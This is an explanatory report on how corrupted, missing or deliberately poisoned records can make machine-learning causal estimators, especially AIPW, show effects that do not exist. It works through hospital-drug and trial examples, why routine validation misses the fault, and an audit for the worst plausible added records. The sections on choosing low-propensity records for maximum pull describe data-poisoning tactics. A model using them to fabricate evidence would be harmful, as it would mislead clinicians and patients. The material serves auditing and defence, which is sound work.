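# How Corrupted Training Data Can Make Learned Models Confirm False Causal Claims

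## What it means for a learned model to confirm a causal claim

Researchers in medicine, economics and public policy often cannot use a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, to settle a question of cause and effect. They instead estimate the effect from existing records, such as hospital files. Many now use machine learning to do this. A model learns from the records how each kind of patient fares with and without the treatment, and a formula turns its predictions into an estimated effect. When some records are false, or true ones are selectively missing, this procedure can produce a clear effect for a treatment that does nothing.

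In a hypothetical case, a hospital network pools the records of 1,000 patients with the same illness to find out whether a drug lowers the risk of dying within 30 days. The drug has no effect, but a fault in one hospital's export software causes ten patients who took the drug and died to be listed as survivors. An analyst fits a model, adjusts for how ill the patients were, and estimates that the drug cuts mortality from 12% to 7%. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that remain plausible after allowing for chance) runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points. By the usual standard this is a significant result in favour of the drug, but the apparent effect is due entirely to the ten incorrect records.

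In this report, "spurious confirmation" means a model's apparent support for a causal claim when that support comes from corrupted data and not from the world. "Corrupted data" means data whose records are wrong, fabricated, duplicated or selectively missing, whether by accident or by design. "Spurious confirmation" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, and the relevant work is spread across fields that seldom cite each other, mainly causal statistics, machine-learning security and research integrity.

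The pooling in the example is common practice. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, points out that observational studies increasingly combine records from hospitals, registries, contractors and data brokers whose quality controls differ, and that some of these sources may be able to add records of their choosing that pass routine checks.

### The effect that nobody can observe

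To say exactly what the analyst got wrong, one needs a definition of the right answer. Statisticians usually give it in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has two of them: Y(1), what would happen with the drug, and Y(0), what would happen without it. Let Y be 1 if the patient dies within 30 days and 0 otherwise. The effect of the drug on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of this difference over the whole population:

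ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In the example the ATE is zero. A negative value would mean that the drug saves lives.

No patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give this its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. The obvious way round it is to compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and this can go badly wrong. Here are the network's records as they would look without the export fault:

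| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 16 deaths among 400 (4%) | 4 deaths among 100 (4%) |
| Severe illness | 20 deaths among 100 (20%) | 80 deaths among 400 (20%) |
| All patients | 36 deaths among 500 (7.2%) | 84 deaths among 500 (16.8%) |

In the bottom row, mortality is 9.6 percentage points lower with the drug, but the doctors gave it mostly to mildly ill patients, who were likely to live without it. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both who receives the treatment and the outcome.

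The remedy is to compare like with like and then average. With X for the patient's characteristics (here only severity) and T for treatment (1 or 0), the adjustment formula is

ATE = E[ E(Y | T = 1, X) − E(Y | T = 0, X) ]

The inner terms are death rates with and without the drug among patients of the same severity. The outer average is over the mix of severities in the population. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, describes this as a regression function averaged over the distribution of the covariates, and many other causal quantities have the same form. In the table, the difference is 4% − 4% = 0 for the mildly ill and 20% − 20% = 0 for the severely ill, so the formula correctly gives zero.

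The model gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. Consistency means that the outcome in the data is the patient's potential outcome under the treatment they received. Ignorability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, who gets the drug is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Ignorability fails if doctors also consider something the data leave out, such as frailty. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, state that the validity of this assumption "cannot be assessed from data" and has to be judged from knowledge of the field. Applied researchers sometimes know that it fails. *Prehospital transport prioritization and time-varying selection bias in traffic-related multi-patient incidents*, a nationwide cohort study, used a registry with no physiological measure of injury severity, so it presents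 its estimates as adjusted associations rather than causal effects.

The remaining assumption, overlap, requires every kind of patient to have a real chance of getting the drug and of not getting it. If no severely ill patient had taken it, the table's cell for treated, severely ill patients would be empty, with nothing to average.

When the export fault is put back, it records ten of the 20 deaths among severely ill patients on the drug as survivals, so that cell shows 10% mortality. The difference is still zero for mild cases but is now −10 points for severe ones. Since each group makes up half the population, the formula returns −5 points, even though the doctors and patients behaved exactly as before. Strictly speaking, the ten rows break consistency, because the outcome in the file is no longer the outcome the patient had, but the formula includes no check for this.

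### Where the flexible models come in

With one characteristic that has two levels, an analyst can do all this by counting. Real files have dozens of characteristics, and hardly any two patients match on all of them, so the analyst needs a model to estimate the death rate for combinations that occur once or never. The model might be a fixed linear formula or a flexible one that can fit many shapes of relation.

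Flexible methods can estimate causal effects more accurately than ordinary regression. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, simulated data with four confounders and a known effect, then gave the estimators only nonlinear transformations of those confounders. Even with 5,000 records, ordinary linear and logistic regression missed the true effect by nearly 30%. Ensembles that combine several learners missed it by 8 to 10%, and a pretrained network by less than 2%. In an easier version, where straight-line formulas were correct, plain regression did best. The main argument for flexible methods is that nobody knows in advance whether straight-line formulas will be correct for their data.

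An analyst can use such a model in two ways. It can predict the outcome under each treatment by learning μ₁(X) = E(Y | T = 1, X) and μ₀(X) = E(Y | T = 0, X). The ATE is then the average of μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) over all patients. Or it can learn the propensity score e(X), the probability that a patient with characteristics X gets the drug. In the example, e(X) is 0.8 for mild illness and 0.2 for severe illness. The analyst then weights each treated patient by 1/e(X) and each untreated patient by 1/(1 − e(X)), so a severely ill patient on the drug counts as five patients, to represent similar patients who did not get it. Statisticians call μ₁, μ₀ and e nuisance models because they are only steps toward estimating the ATE.

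Several well-known methods follow the first route with neural networks. The simplest is the T-Net, which Curth and van der Schaar (2021) describe in *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. It trains one network on treated patients and another on untreated patients, and estimates the effect for any patient as the difference between the two predictions. TARNet, which Shalit and colleagues introduced, has common layers that learn from everyone, followed by two "heads", one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. Each record updates the common layers and only the head for that patient's group. Sharing layers helps when data are scarce. On a benchmark with 747 units, real characteristics and simulated outcomes, Curth and van der Schaar found that the error in estimated individual effects was 0.69 for TARNet and 0.77 for the T-Net.

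That advantage concerns effects on individuals, and it can nearly disappear for the average effect. In the original TARNet experiments, on an earlier version of the same benchmark, TARNet had an error of 0.28 in the average effect and a pair of straight-line regressions had 0.31, although TARNet's error for individuals was less than half that of the regressions. TARNet is still used, and in one recent benchmark, *Composable Causality* (2026), it had the lowest error of the effect estimators compared.

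*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) describes causal forests, which are built from decision trees. Each tree splits the patients by their characteristics into small groups, or leaves, whose members are alike. Within each leaf, the method treats the data as though they came from a small randomised experiment and subtracts the mean outcome of the untreated patients from that of the treated. The forest averages the estimates of many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. A later application, *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019), first fits one forest to predict the outcome and another to predict treatment, then uses both to grow the causal forest.

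Researchers can check such methods for false effects by choosing an outcome that dates from before the treatment. The treatment cannot have changed it, so any effect the model finds is an error. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) includes three such tests of TARNet, causal forests and newer pretrained models. The tests show whether a method tends to find false effects in accurate records, but not whether false records would mislead it. A tree that groups the severely ill into one leaf would include the ten false survivors in that leaf's treated mean.

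### AIPW, and the limits of double robustness

Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) uses both routes at once. For each patient the analyst computes

μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T·(Y − μ₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − T)·(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − e(X))

and the estimated ATE is the mean of these values. The first difference is the outcome model's own answer. The other two terms are corrections: they take the amount by which the model missed each patient's actual outcome and weight it by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that the patient had. If the outcome model is systematically off for some kind of patient, the weighted misses add up and push the estimate back.

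The method has a property known as double robustness. The estimate approaches the true ATE as data accumulate if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right, even when the other is wrong. The expression for its bias in Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, shows why. With hats for fitted models, it is

Bias = E[ (e − ê) · { (μ₁ − μ̂₁)/ê + (μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − ê) } ]

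Each part of the bias is the product of the error in the propensity model and an error in the outcome model, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. When both models are wrong, the errors multiply, and the resulting bias can be worse than either error alone would suggest. *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* explains that this protection against bias applies to the point estimate and does not automatically provide a trustworthy confidence interval.

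Kim explains that double robustness guards against errors in the models, but not against records that someone has selected to move the answer. In the hospital example, an analyst with perfect nuisance models (the true death rates and the true propensity scores) still gets the false effect in full, because the correction terms pull the estimate away from the correct model and towards the false rows. The first part of the formula is zero for everyone. But among the severely ill patients on the drug, the file shows ten deaths where the model correctly predicts 20. With a weight of five for each patient, that shortfall of ten comes to −50, or −5 percentage points when averaged over 1,000 patients.

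The weights also explain why so few rows were enough, because a wrong outcome affects the estimate most where overlap is thin. If the same ten errors had been among mildly ill patients on the drug, each would have had a weight of 1.25 and the false effect would have been 1.25 points.

A larger dataset does not help either if the same share of its rows is wrong. With 10,000 patients and 1% of rows wrong, the estimate would still be −5 points, but the interval would narrow to roughly −6.3 to −3.7, making the analyst more confident in an effect that does not exist.

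### Kinds of corruption

It is useful to sort corruption by what happens to the records, because the traces differ.

| What happens | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Records added | The file gains invented patients who were severely ill, took the drug and lived |
| Records altered | Deaths on the drug turn into survivals |
| Values hidden | The outcome is blank for some patients who died on the drug |
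| Records deleted | The whole rows of those patients are gone |
| Records repeated | Survivors who took the drug appear several times |

In the first two cases, the file contains something untrue, which someone could in principle find by going back to the ward. In the other three, every value in the file may be correct. Suppose the ten patients had been missing from the file instead of being recorded as survivors. Mortality among the severely ill on the drug would then be ten in 90, and the formula would return −4.4 points. This false effect is nearly as large as the earlier one, even though every row in the file is true.

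Security researchers have studied these quieter forms as attacks. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) steer the conclusions of a Bayesian analysis by deleting and repeating true observations. *Deception by Omission* (2023) explains why an attacker would hide values instead of altering them. Altered values may be detectable, while missing values are so common in honest data that a few more attract little notice. Missing values are also hard to correct for, because a sound remedy depends on knowing why they are missing, and this generally cannot be learned from the data (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024, *Exploiting the Data Gap*).

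The other way to sort corruption is by cause. It may be an error, like the faulty export, or fraud, as when a contractor invents patients to meet a quota. It may also be an attack, known as data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data to change what a model learns or reports. Fraud and data poisoning overlap when a researcher invents patients to produce a significant effect.

An accident can distort the estimate as much as an attack, because the estimate depends only on the rows, but it is less likely to. If the export fault had lost half the deaths among the severely ill in both groups, recorded mortality would have been 10% with or without the drug, and the estimated effect would have stayed at zero. Corruption can create an effect where none exists only if it affects the treated and the untreated differently. An accident may do that, but an attacker chooses rows for that purpose.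 In Kim's simulations, adding plausible records at random hardly changed the estimate, while adding deliberately chosen ones changed it a lot.

### Two problems that accurate data can also have

Confounding and overfitting can also make a model support a false claim, but unlike corruption, they can happen when every record is true and none is missing.

The first table shows confounding. The 9.6-point gap between patients on the drug and the rest came from accurate records, and it disappeared once the analyst adjusted for severity. If the file had not recorded severity, the gap would have remained even after cleaning the data. The false effect in the faulty file came from corruption instead. The adjustment there was complete, and only correcting the ten rows could have removed the effect.

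Overfitting occurs when a flexible model learns the accidents of its sample along with the pattern. For causal estimates, the harm often shows up in the confidence interval. In the easier of the two simulations by Weckstein and colleagues, with only 200 records, ensembles that included the correct formula among their candidates produced "95%" intervals that contained the true effect only 87 to 88% of the time when the same records were used both to fit the nuisance models and to compute the estimate. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which each patient's predictions come from models fitted without that patient's data. More data generally helps with overfitting too, but not with a fault that affects a constant share of the rows.

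Unmeasured confounding and data poisoning therefore require separate checks. A conventional sensitivity analysis holds the sample fixed and estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result, while a poisoning audit holds the causal assumptions fixed and varies the records. Kim notes that a finding can pass either test and fail the other.

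## Why ordinary validation can pass on corrupted data

Before publishing a result like the one for the hospital network's drug, an analyst would normally test it, perhaps by scoring the model on patients left out of training, recomputing the interval by resampling, or trying a different model. These checks are worth running, but almost all of them reuse the file that contains the false records, which limits what they can find.

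### Two worlds, one file

A randomized trial is a simpler example than the hospital's study because it has no confounding. The trial randomly assigns 5,000 people to a treatment and 5,000 to a control group, and staff record who recovers. It could take place in either of two hypothetical worlds. In the null world, the treatment does nothing and half of each group recovers, but someone edits the records. Each treated person who didn't recover has a 4% chance of being changed to a recovery, and each untreated person who recovered has a 4% chance of being changed to a failure. As a result, about 2% of the records in each group are false. In the effect world, 52% of people recover with the treatment and 48% without it, and every record is accurate.

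The chance that a treated person's record shows a recovery is 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.52 in the null world, and it is also 0.52 in the effect world. For an untreated person it is 0.48 in both. Files from the two worlds therefore have exactly the same probability distribution, so any procedure whose only input is the file, from a subtraction done by hand to a large neural network, will give the same results with the same probabilities in both. A standard significance test finds an effect in about 98% of files from the effect world, as the trial's designers would want, but also in about 98% of files from the null world, where the treatment has no effect.

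A better algorithm cannot tell from the file alone whether the records are accurate or corrupted. That requires outside information, such as the original patient notes, a second registry, or knowledge of who could edit the records.

### How far a share of bad records can move a result

The usual mathematical description of bad data comes from the statistician Peter Huber. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a paper first published in 1964, looked for estimators between the mean and the median that hold up well when some of the data are contaminated. In his model the analyst's records come from the mixture

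(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of accurate records, ε is the share of bad ones, and Q is any distribution at all. Because Q has no restrictions, it covers typing errors as well as whatever records would be most useful to a fraudster.

When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, changing a share ε of them in a group moves the group's mean by at most ε, because each change moves one outcome by at most 1. If someone changes that share in each of two groups, raising outcomes in one and lowering them in the other, the difference between the means moves by at most 2ε. With ε at 2%, a treatment that does nothing can appear to have an effect of 4 percentage points, as in the null world.

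The editor reaches this limit only by choosing records according to their outcomes. Huber's mixture replaces records regardless of outcome, so half of the invented recoveries replace real ones. The recovery rates become 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51 and 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, and the false effect is ε instead of 2ε. Statisticians call the editor's stronger kind of corruption total-variation contamination. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, compared how many records a test needs to tell two hypotheses apart when an adversary can add records, remove them, or alter them freely. They proved that the three kinds of contamination are equally powerful up to constant factors, once ε is rescaled by a factor of about two at most. They also found pairs of hypotheses for which a test designed for one level of contamination does no better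 than chance when the true level is very slightly higher. An analyst who allows for 2% bad records therefore needs to be fairly sure that 2% is an upper limit.

ε is a share of each group, not of the whole file. If only 200 of 10,000 people took the treatment, corrupting 2% of the file is enough to replace every treated person. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves that in regression, an adversary who can alter the explanatory variables as well as the outcomes can make an effect indistinguishable from an equally large effect of the opposite sign.

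*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves that no estimator can remove the error caused by corrupted data when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. With p variables and n records, a fraction ε of them corrupted, the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least of the order of p/n or ε², whichever is larger. Collecting more records shrinks p/n towards zero but does not change ε². Robust estimators are still useful because some of them stay close to this lower bound, while a single extreme value can shift an ordinary average by any amount.

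The same reasoning lets an analyst report a result more honestly, as a range. *Quantifying Error in the Presence of Confounders for Causal Inference* (2019) treats a hidden confounder as an adversary that changes the outcomes of a fraction of the units, and uses that fraction to derive a range for the causal effect. In the trial, if up to 2% of the outcomes in each group could be false, an observed difference of 4 points could reflect a true difference of anywhere from 0 to 8 points, before allowing for chance.

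### Why more data increases false confidence

Suppose the editor in the null world flips exactly 100 outcomes in each group of 5,000, and that exactly half of each group really recovered. The file then shows 2,600 recoveries with the treatment and 2,400 without it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.52 × 0.48/5,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/5,000) ≈ 0.010

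The difference of 0.04 is about 4.0 standard errors. Analysts call the number of standard errors z and conventionally count a result as significant when z exceeds 1.96. If the records were accurate and the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in about six trials in 100,000. In the table, the share of false records stays at 2% while the size of the trial varies.

| People per group | False records per group | z | 95% interval for the effect |
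|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 1.3 | −2.2 to 10.2 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 12.7 | 3.4 to 4.6 points |

The false effect is 4 points in every row. In the small trial, the interval includes zero, so a careful analyst would report an inconclusive result. In the large trial, the interval excludes the true value by a wide margin.

As the sample size n grows, the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the share of false records needed for a significant result. Flipping about 50 outcomes (1%) in each group is enough with groups of 5,000, and about 700 (0.07%) with groups of a million.

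Survey researchers call this pattern the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, with margins of error too small to see on a graph. The 95% intervals from a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the large survey in April 2021 was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

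Nobody had tampered with that survey. It went wrong because of who answered. The researchers express the error of such an average as a product:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey includes it, N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the spread of the answers. If ρ is fixed, more responses reduce the error only through the middle term, which stays large until the survey covers much of the population. But the reported margin of error keeps shrinking as responses are added. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if ρ and the sampled fraction n/N stay constant, the error measured in standard errors grows with √n, as z does in the table.

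Something similar happens with causal discovery methods, which infer a graph of which variables influence which from a dataset, instead of estimating one effect. Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, calculated how strong a spurious correlation must be before one such method favors a graph with a false causal link. For N records, the threshold is about √(log N/N), which is 0.083 for 1,000 records and 0.030 for 10,000. They studied normally distributed variables and a hidden confounder, so their formula is only a rough guide to the trial. The false correlation between treatment and recovery in the trial is 0.04, which is below the threshold for the smallest trial in the table and above it for the middle one.

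### What the routine checks can catch

To measure **held-out accuracy**, the analyst trains a model on, say, 80% of the file and scores its predictions on the rest. A random split puts about the same share of false records in both parts, so the false pattern also appears in the test records. In the corrupted trial, a model that has learned the false effect, and so predicts recovery for treated people and failure for everyone else, is right about 52% of the time on held-out records, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the treatment. Held-out accuracy does expose a model that has memorised odd records, because those records do not recur in the test. It can also reveal corruption if the test records come from a source without the same fault, such as a hospital that uses different export software.

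**Cross-fitting.** Analysts usually combine cross-fitting with a formula such as AIPW, whose estimates change little when the nuisance models have small errors. Kim points out that this property, called Neyman orthogonality, protects against chosen records no better than double robustness does.

Cross-fitting can increase a false record's influence on the estimate. If a model has memorised the outcome of a patient falsely recorded as surviving, its prediction matches the record and the correction term for that patient is zero. A cross-fitted model was not trained on that patient's record, so the formula multiplies the full gap between prediction and record by 1/e(X). *Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, for inverse-probability weighting, even using the true propensity scores does not prevent severe bias.

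**Bootstrap intervals.** The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the file, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. The treated group in each new sample contains about 100 false records, usually between 80 and 120. The interval again runs from about 2 to 6 points, because the bootstrap measures chance variation around the corrupted answer. It is better at exposing a single false record that dominates the estimate. Roughly 37% of the samples will miss that record, so the estimates may fall into two separate clusters. With 100 false records per group, practically no sample misses them all.

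**Permutation tests.** The analyst shuffles the treatment labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the one in the unshuffled data. In the corrupted trial this happens about six times in 100,000, so the test rejects chance as an explanation. That result is correct, because recorded recovery is associated with treatment in the file. But the test cannot establish whether the association arose in the patients or in the records. A permutation test is useful for detecting standard errors that are too small and faulty software that finds effects in pure noise.

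If a regression, a forest and a neural network all give about the same effect, the result probably does not depend on the form of any one model. But all three learned from the same false records, so they are not independent evidence for the effect. Disagreement can be more informative. When a method based on medians gives a very different answer from one based on means, extreme values are a likely reason. This comparison does not help detect flipped outcomes in the trial, because a false recovery looks like any other recovery. Agreement between datasets that different people collected in different ways is much stronger evidence than agreement between models trained on the same data.

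**Placebo treatments.** The analyst replaces the treatment with a fake one generated at random and checks that its estimated effect is near zero. The corrupted trial passes this check because the false records follow the real treatment and are unrelated to the fake one. Like permutation, this check mostly tests the software. A more demanding version uses a real treatment known to have no effect on the outcome.

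### When a negative control exposes corruption

Epidemiologists call that kind of comparison a negative control, a term that *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised in their field. A negative-control exposure is a treatment that cannot affect the outcome under study. A negative-control outcome is one that the treatment under study cannot affect, like the pre-treatment outcomes that researchers use to test causal forests.

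Besides being unaffected by the treatment, a negative control must share the bias that the analyst wants to detect, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). When the bias comes from errors in the records, the control and the outcome being studied must have a common source of measurement error. Suppose the hospital's export software drops the codes for all serious events in patients who took the drug. Hip fractures, which the drug cannot prevent, will then look rarer among treated patients too, and the analyst can detect the fault. If the software overwrites only the code for death, the fracture figures will look normal and the check will miss the fault. It will also miss a forgery that changes only the deaths.

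*Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) shows how easily researchers can pick the wrong control when checking for detection bias, which occurs when doctors look harder for an outcome in one group than in the other. One study examined whether patients with high potassium should stop a drug that raises it, and used bone fractures as the negative control. Doctors find high potassium through routine blood tests, whereas a fracture usually sends the patient to hospital, so normal fracture figures gave no information about uneven testing. Another laboratory value, such as cholesterol, would have been a better control.

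An alternative is to check the main outcome itself during a period when the treatment cannot yet work. Some studies of COVID-19 vaccines compared infections in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies had formed. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes an earlier study of older people, in which flu vaccination was associated with almost the same reduction in hospital admissions before the flu season as during it. The vaccine could hardly have caused the earlier reduction. The bias there was confounding, but the design also suits corrupted records, because the same people enter the same outcome in the same field of the database. The check would miss a fault that began only later, or a forger who knew about it and left the early period alone.

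A well-chosen control can also miss a fault because the event it measures is too rare. Suppose a fault erases a fifth of the recorded events among 5,000 treated people and none among 5,000 untreated people. For an event that happens to half of them, the false difference is 10 points and z is about 10. For an event that happens to 1%, the difference is 0.2 points and z is about 1, so the control will usually show no significant difference. Bots and colleagues add that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the control. They also cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the main comparison's bias. Many of the null results in that literature are therefore hard to interpret.

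A failed control is more informative than a passed one, but it does not identify what caused the failure. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) lists confounding, measurement error and problems with missing data among the possible causes. Some researchers use dozens of negative controls to estimate how large the systematic errors in a database tend to be, then widen their intervals accordingly. This helps when the same errors affect the controls and the main comparison, but not when false records concern only the drug under study.

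### Whether flexible models make matters worse

In theory, a more flexible model can either limit the damage from false records or make it worse, and the hospital file illustrates both effects. A linear regression that adjusts for severity but has a single coefficient for the drug estimates an effect of −5 points for everybody, including the mildly ill, whose records are all accurate. A flexible model estimates 0 for the mildly ill and −10 for the severely ill, so the damage is confined to the group with false records but is twice as large there. Both models give an average effect of −5 points across all patients.

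The argument against flexible models is that they can fit false records without fitting the accurate ones much worse. To fit a cluster of false records, a rigid formula has to change its predictions for many accurate records, and the analyst may notice the poorer fit. A flexible model needs to change only the predictions nearby. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) derives how much error such corruption can cause when an adversary knows which case the model will predict and may alter a share η of the training examples. The best possible learner then has an excess error of about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The VC dimension, d, measures flexibility as the largest number of cases that the models under consideration can label in every possible combination.

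Their proof treats the problem as one of guessing the bias of d different coins, and the same idea applies to patients. If there are d equally common types of patient, each with its own recovery rate, an adversary who can corrupt a share η of all records can corrupt a share dη of one type's records by targeting only that type. With η at 0.1% and 100 types, that is 10% of the chosen type's records. This seriously threatens a prediction for one patient, but it is much less serious for an average over all patients, because the chosen type has only 1/d of the weight and the factor d cancels. Under equal weighting, the average therefore moves by at most η, regardless of how many types the model distinguishes. Where overlap is thin, inverse-propensity weights can make the movement larger.

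Local fitting, by contrast, can keep bad records from affecting distant predictions. In *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied how to learn a curve of unknown shape when a share ε of the outcomes is arbitrary. Ordinary local averaging fails because one enormous value ruins every average that includes it. Their method instead divides the range of the inputs into bins and takes the median outcome in each. Its squared error has one part that shrinks as data accumulate and another, of order ε², that does not. The ε² part does not depend on how smooth the curve is, so allowing for more complicated shapes does not increase the error from contamination.

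These results conflict less than they seem to, because the adversaries differ. Du and colleagues assume that each record is equally likely to be corrupted, so the corrupted records are spread thinly across the bins. An adversary who can choose where to put them, as in Chornomaz and colleagues' work, could fill most of one bin and control its median. Medians are also of little use for an outcome such as death. Among severely ill patients on the drug, the median patient survives whether the file shows 10 or 20 deaths per 100 patients.

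For estimating the average effect, flexibility may therefore matter less than the number of false records and their weights. It matters more for finding out which patients benefit. The 10-point reduction among the severely ill would look like a plausible medical discovery, since the sickest patients often have the most to gain. A suspicious analyst could start with that group, because it has only 100 treated patients and the analyst could check all their records against the ward's own notes.

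## How a few added records move an estimated effect

A plain average over 1,000 patients counts each one equally, so ten false records with ordinary outcomes barely move it. AIPW's inverse-propensity weights count some patients far more than others, and a weight can be 20 or 50 where a treatment is rare. Anyone who can choose which records to add will therefore choose ones that get large weights.

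### The pull of a single record

Write φ for the value that AIPW computes for one record, and ψ̂ for the estimated effect, which is the mean of φ over the n records in the file. Suppose someone adds k records and the analyst leaves the fitted models as they were. The new estimate is the mean over n + k records, and a line of algebra gives the change:

movement = Σ(φⱼ − ψ̂)/(n + k)

The sum includes only the added records. Each term is that record's gain, the distance between its own value and the current estimate. For a treated patient, the gain includes the outcome residual, Y − μ₁(X), divided by the propensity e(X), so a moderate residual produces a very large gain when the propensity is small.

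Suppose a file of 1,000 patients has a recovery score as its outcome, the estimated effect is exactly 0, and the models predict the same score with and without the treatment. Someone then adds ten treated patients who each did 3 points better than predicted. If they are the kind of patient who gets the treatment half the time, each adds 3/0.5 = 6 to the total being averaged, and the estimate moves by 60/1,010, or about 0.06. If they are the kind who gets it 2% of the time, each adds 3/0.02 = 150, and the estimate moves by 1,500/1,010, or about 1.49, even though their outcomes are no further from the predictions.

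| Propensity of the added patients | Gain per record | Movement from ten records | Records needed to move the estimate by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.06 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.30 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 1.49 | 4 |

The large weights let a rare treated patient represent similar untreated ones, but a false record of such a patient gets the same weight as a true one. If the ten added patients had been untreated, each would have had a weight of 1/0.98, and the same residuals would have moved the estimate by only −0.03.

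### When the analyst refits the models

In practice the analyst would fit the models to data that include the added records. With more treated patients of the rare kind, the estimated propensity for such patients would rise and their weight would fall. The outcome model would also predict a higher outcome for them under treatment, which would shrink the residual but increase μ₁ − μ₀ for every patient like them.

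How far the estimate moves depends on where the false records go. Suppose the 1,000 patients fall into ten kinds of 100, with two treated patients in each, and the analyst estimates everything by counting within each kind. If all ten false records go into one kind, it now has 12 treated patients, and their average outcome rises by 30/12 = 2.5 points. That kind makes up 110/1,010 of the file, so the estimate moves by 0.27, compared with 1.49 when the models are held fixed. If one false record goes into each kind, every kind has three treated patients, their average rises by 1 point, and the estimate moves by 1.0. Adding more records to one kind soon has little further effect, because its average can never rise by more than 3 points. With 50 treated patients per kind, refitting the models hardly matters. Ten records in one kind then move the estimate by 0.05, compared with 0.06 when the models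 are held fixed.

Counting confines the damage from a false record to one kind of patient, but a regression shares its coefficients across all kinds, so the same record can shift predictions for the others too. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues added points to the training data of four kinds of linear regression, including ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They optimised both the characteristics and the outcome of each point to spoil predictions in general. In a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, their attack changed the dose for 75% of patients, by 93% on average. They did not try to move a treatment effect, so the result shows how vulnerable an outcome model is, but not how far an attack would move an ATE.

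An attacker can also distort the propensity model. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, studied methods that use old records to estimate how well a new rule for choosing treatments would work. These methods weight the records using an estimate of how doctors chose treatments in the past, so an attacker who distorts that estimate also distorts the weights. The weights multiply over several visits, so a patient whose treatment had a probability of 0.2 at each of three visits can get a weight of 125. Lobo and colleagues altered existing records instead of adding new ones, and changing 3 to 5% of the recorded states produced an error of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best rule for treating HIV. Of the five methods they attacked, the doubly robust one was among the least resistant. Dividing by the total of the weights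 does not alone explain why two of the methods were more resistant, because the doubly robust method does this too.

### Finding the worst plausible additions

To learn how vulnerable an estimate is, an analyst needs to find the most damaging set of records that could realistically have entered the file. Kim's audit computes this set for AIPW. The analyst first specifies a catalog of plausible-looking records, the maximum number an adversary may add, limits on how many may come from each source, and the direction of the attack.

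In Kim's experiments, the catalog stays close to the real data. It contains four candidate records for each patient, two treated and two untreated, all with that patient's characteristics. Their outcomes lie at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the residuals among real patients in the same treatment group, and the adversary may use only one of the four. About one real record in 50 therefore has an outcome at least as extreme as a candidate's. The combination of patient and treatment can still be unusual.

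With the fitted models held fixed, a record's gain does not depend on which other records are added, so the worst set is easy to find. The program sorts the catalog by gain and works down the list, accepting each record that does not break a source limit. Kim proves that the first k records accepted this way are the worst possible k, provided the source limits are nested, as when each contributor belongs to one hospital and each hospital to one network. The method can fail when limits cross each other. Suppose a network accepts one record per hospital and one per month, and the best candidate has a gain of 10 but shares its hospital with one candidate of gain 9 and its month with another. The program accepts the best candidate and must then reject the other two, for a total gain of 10, although those two together would yield 18.

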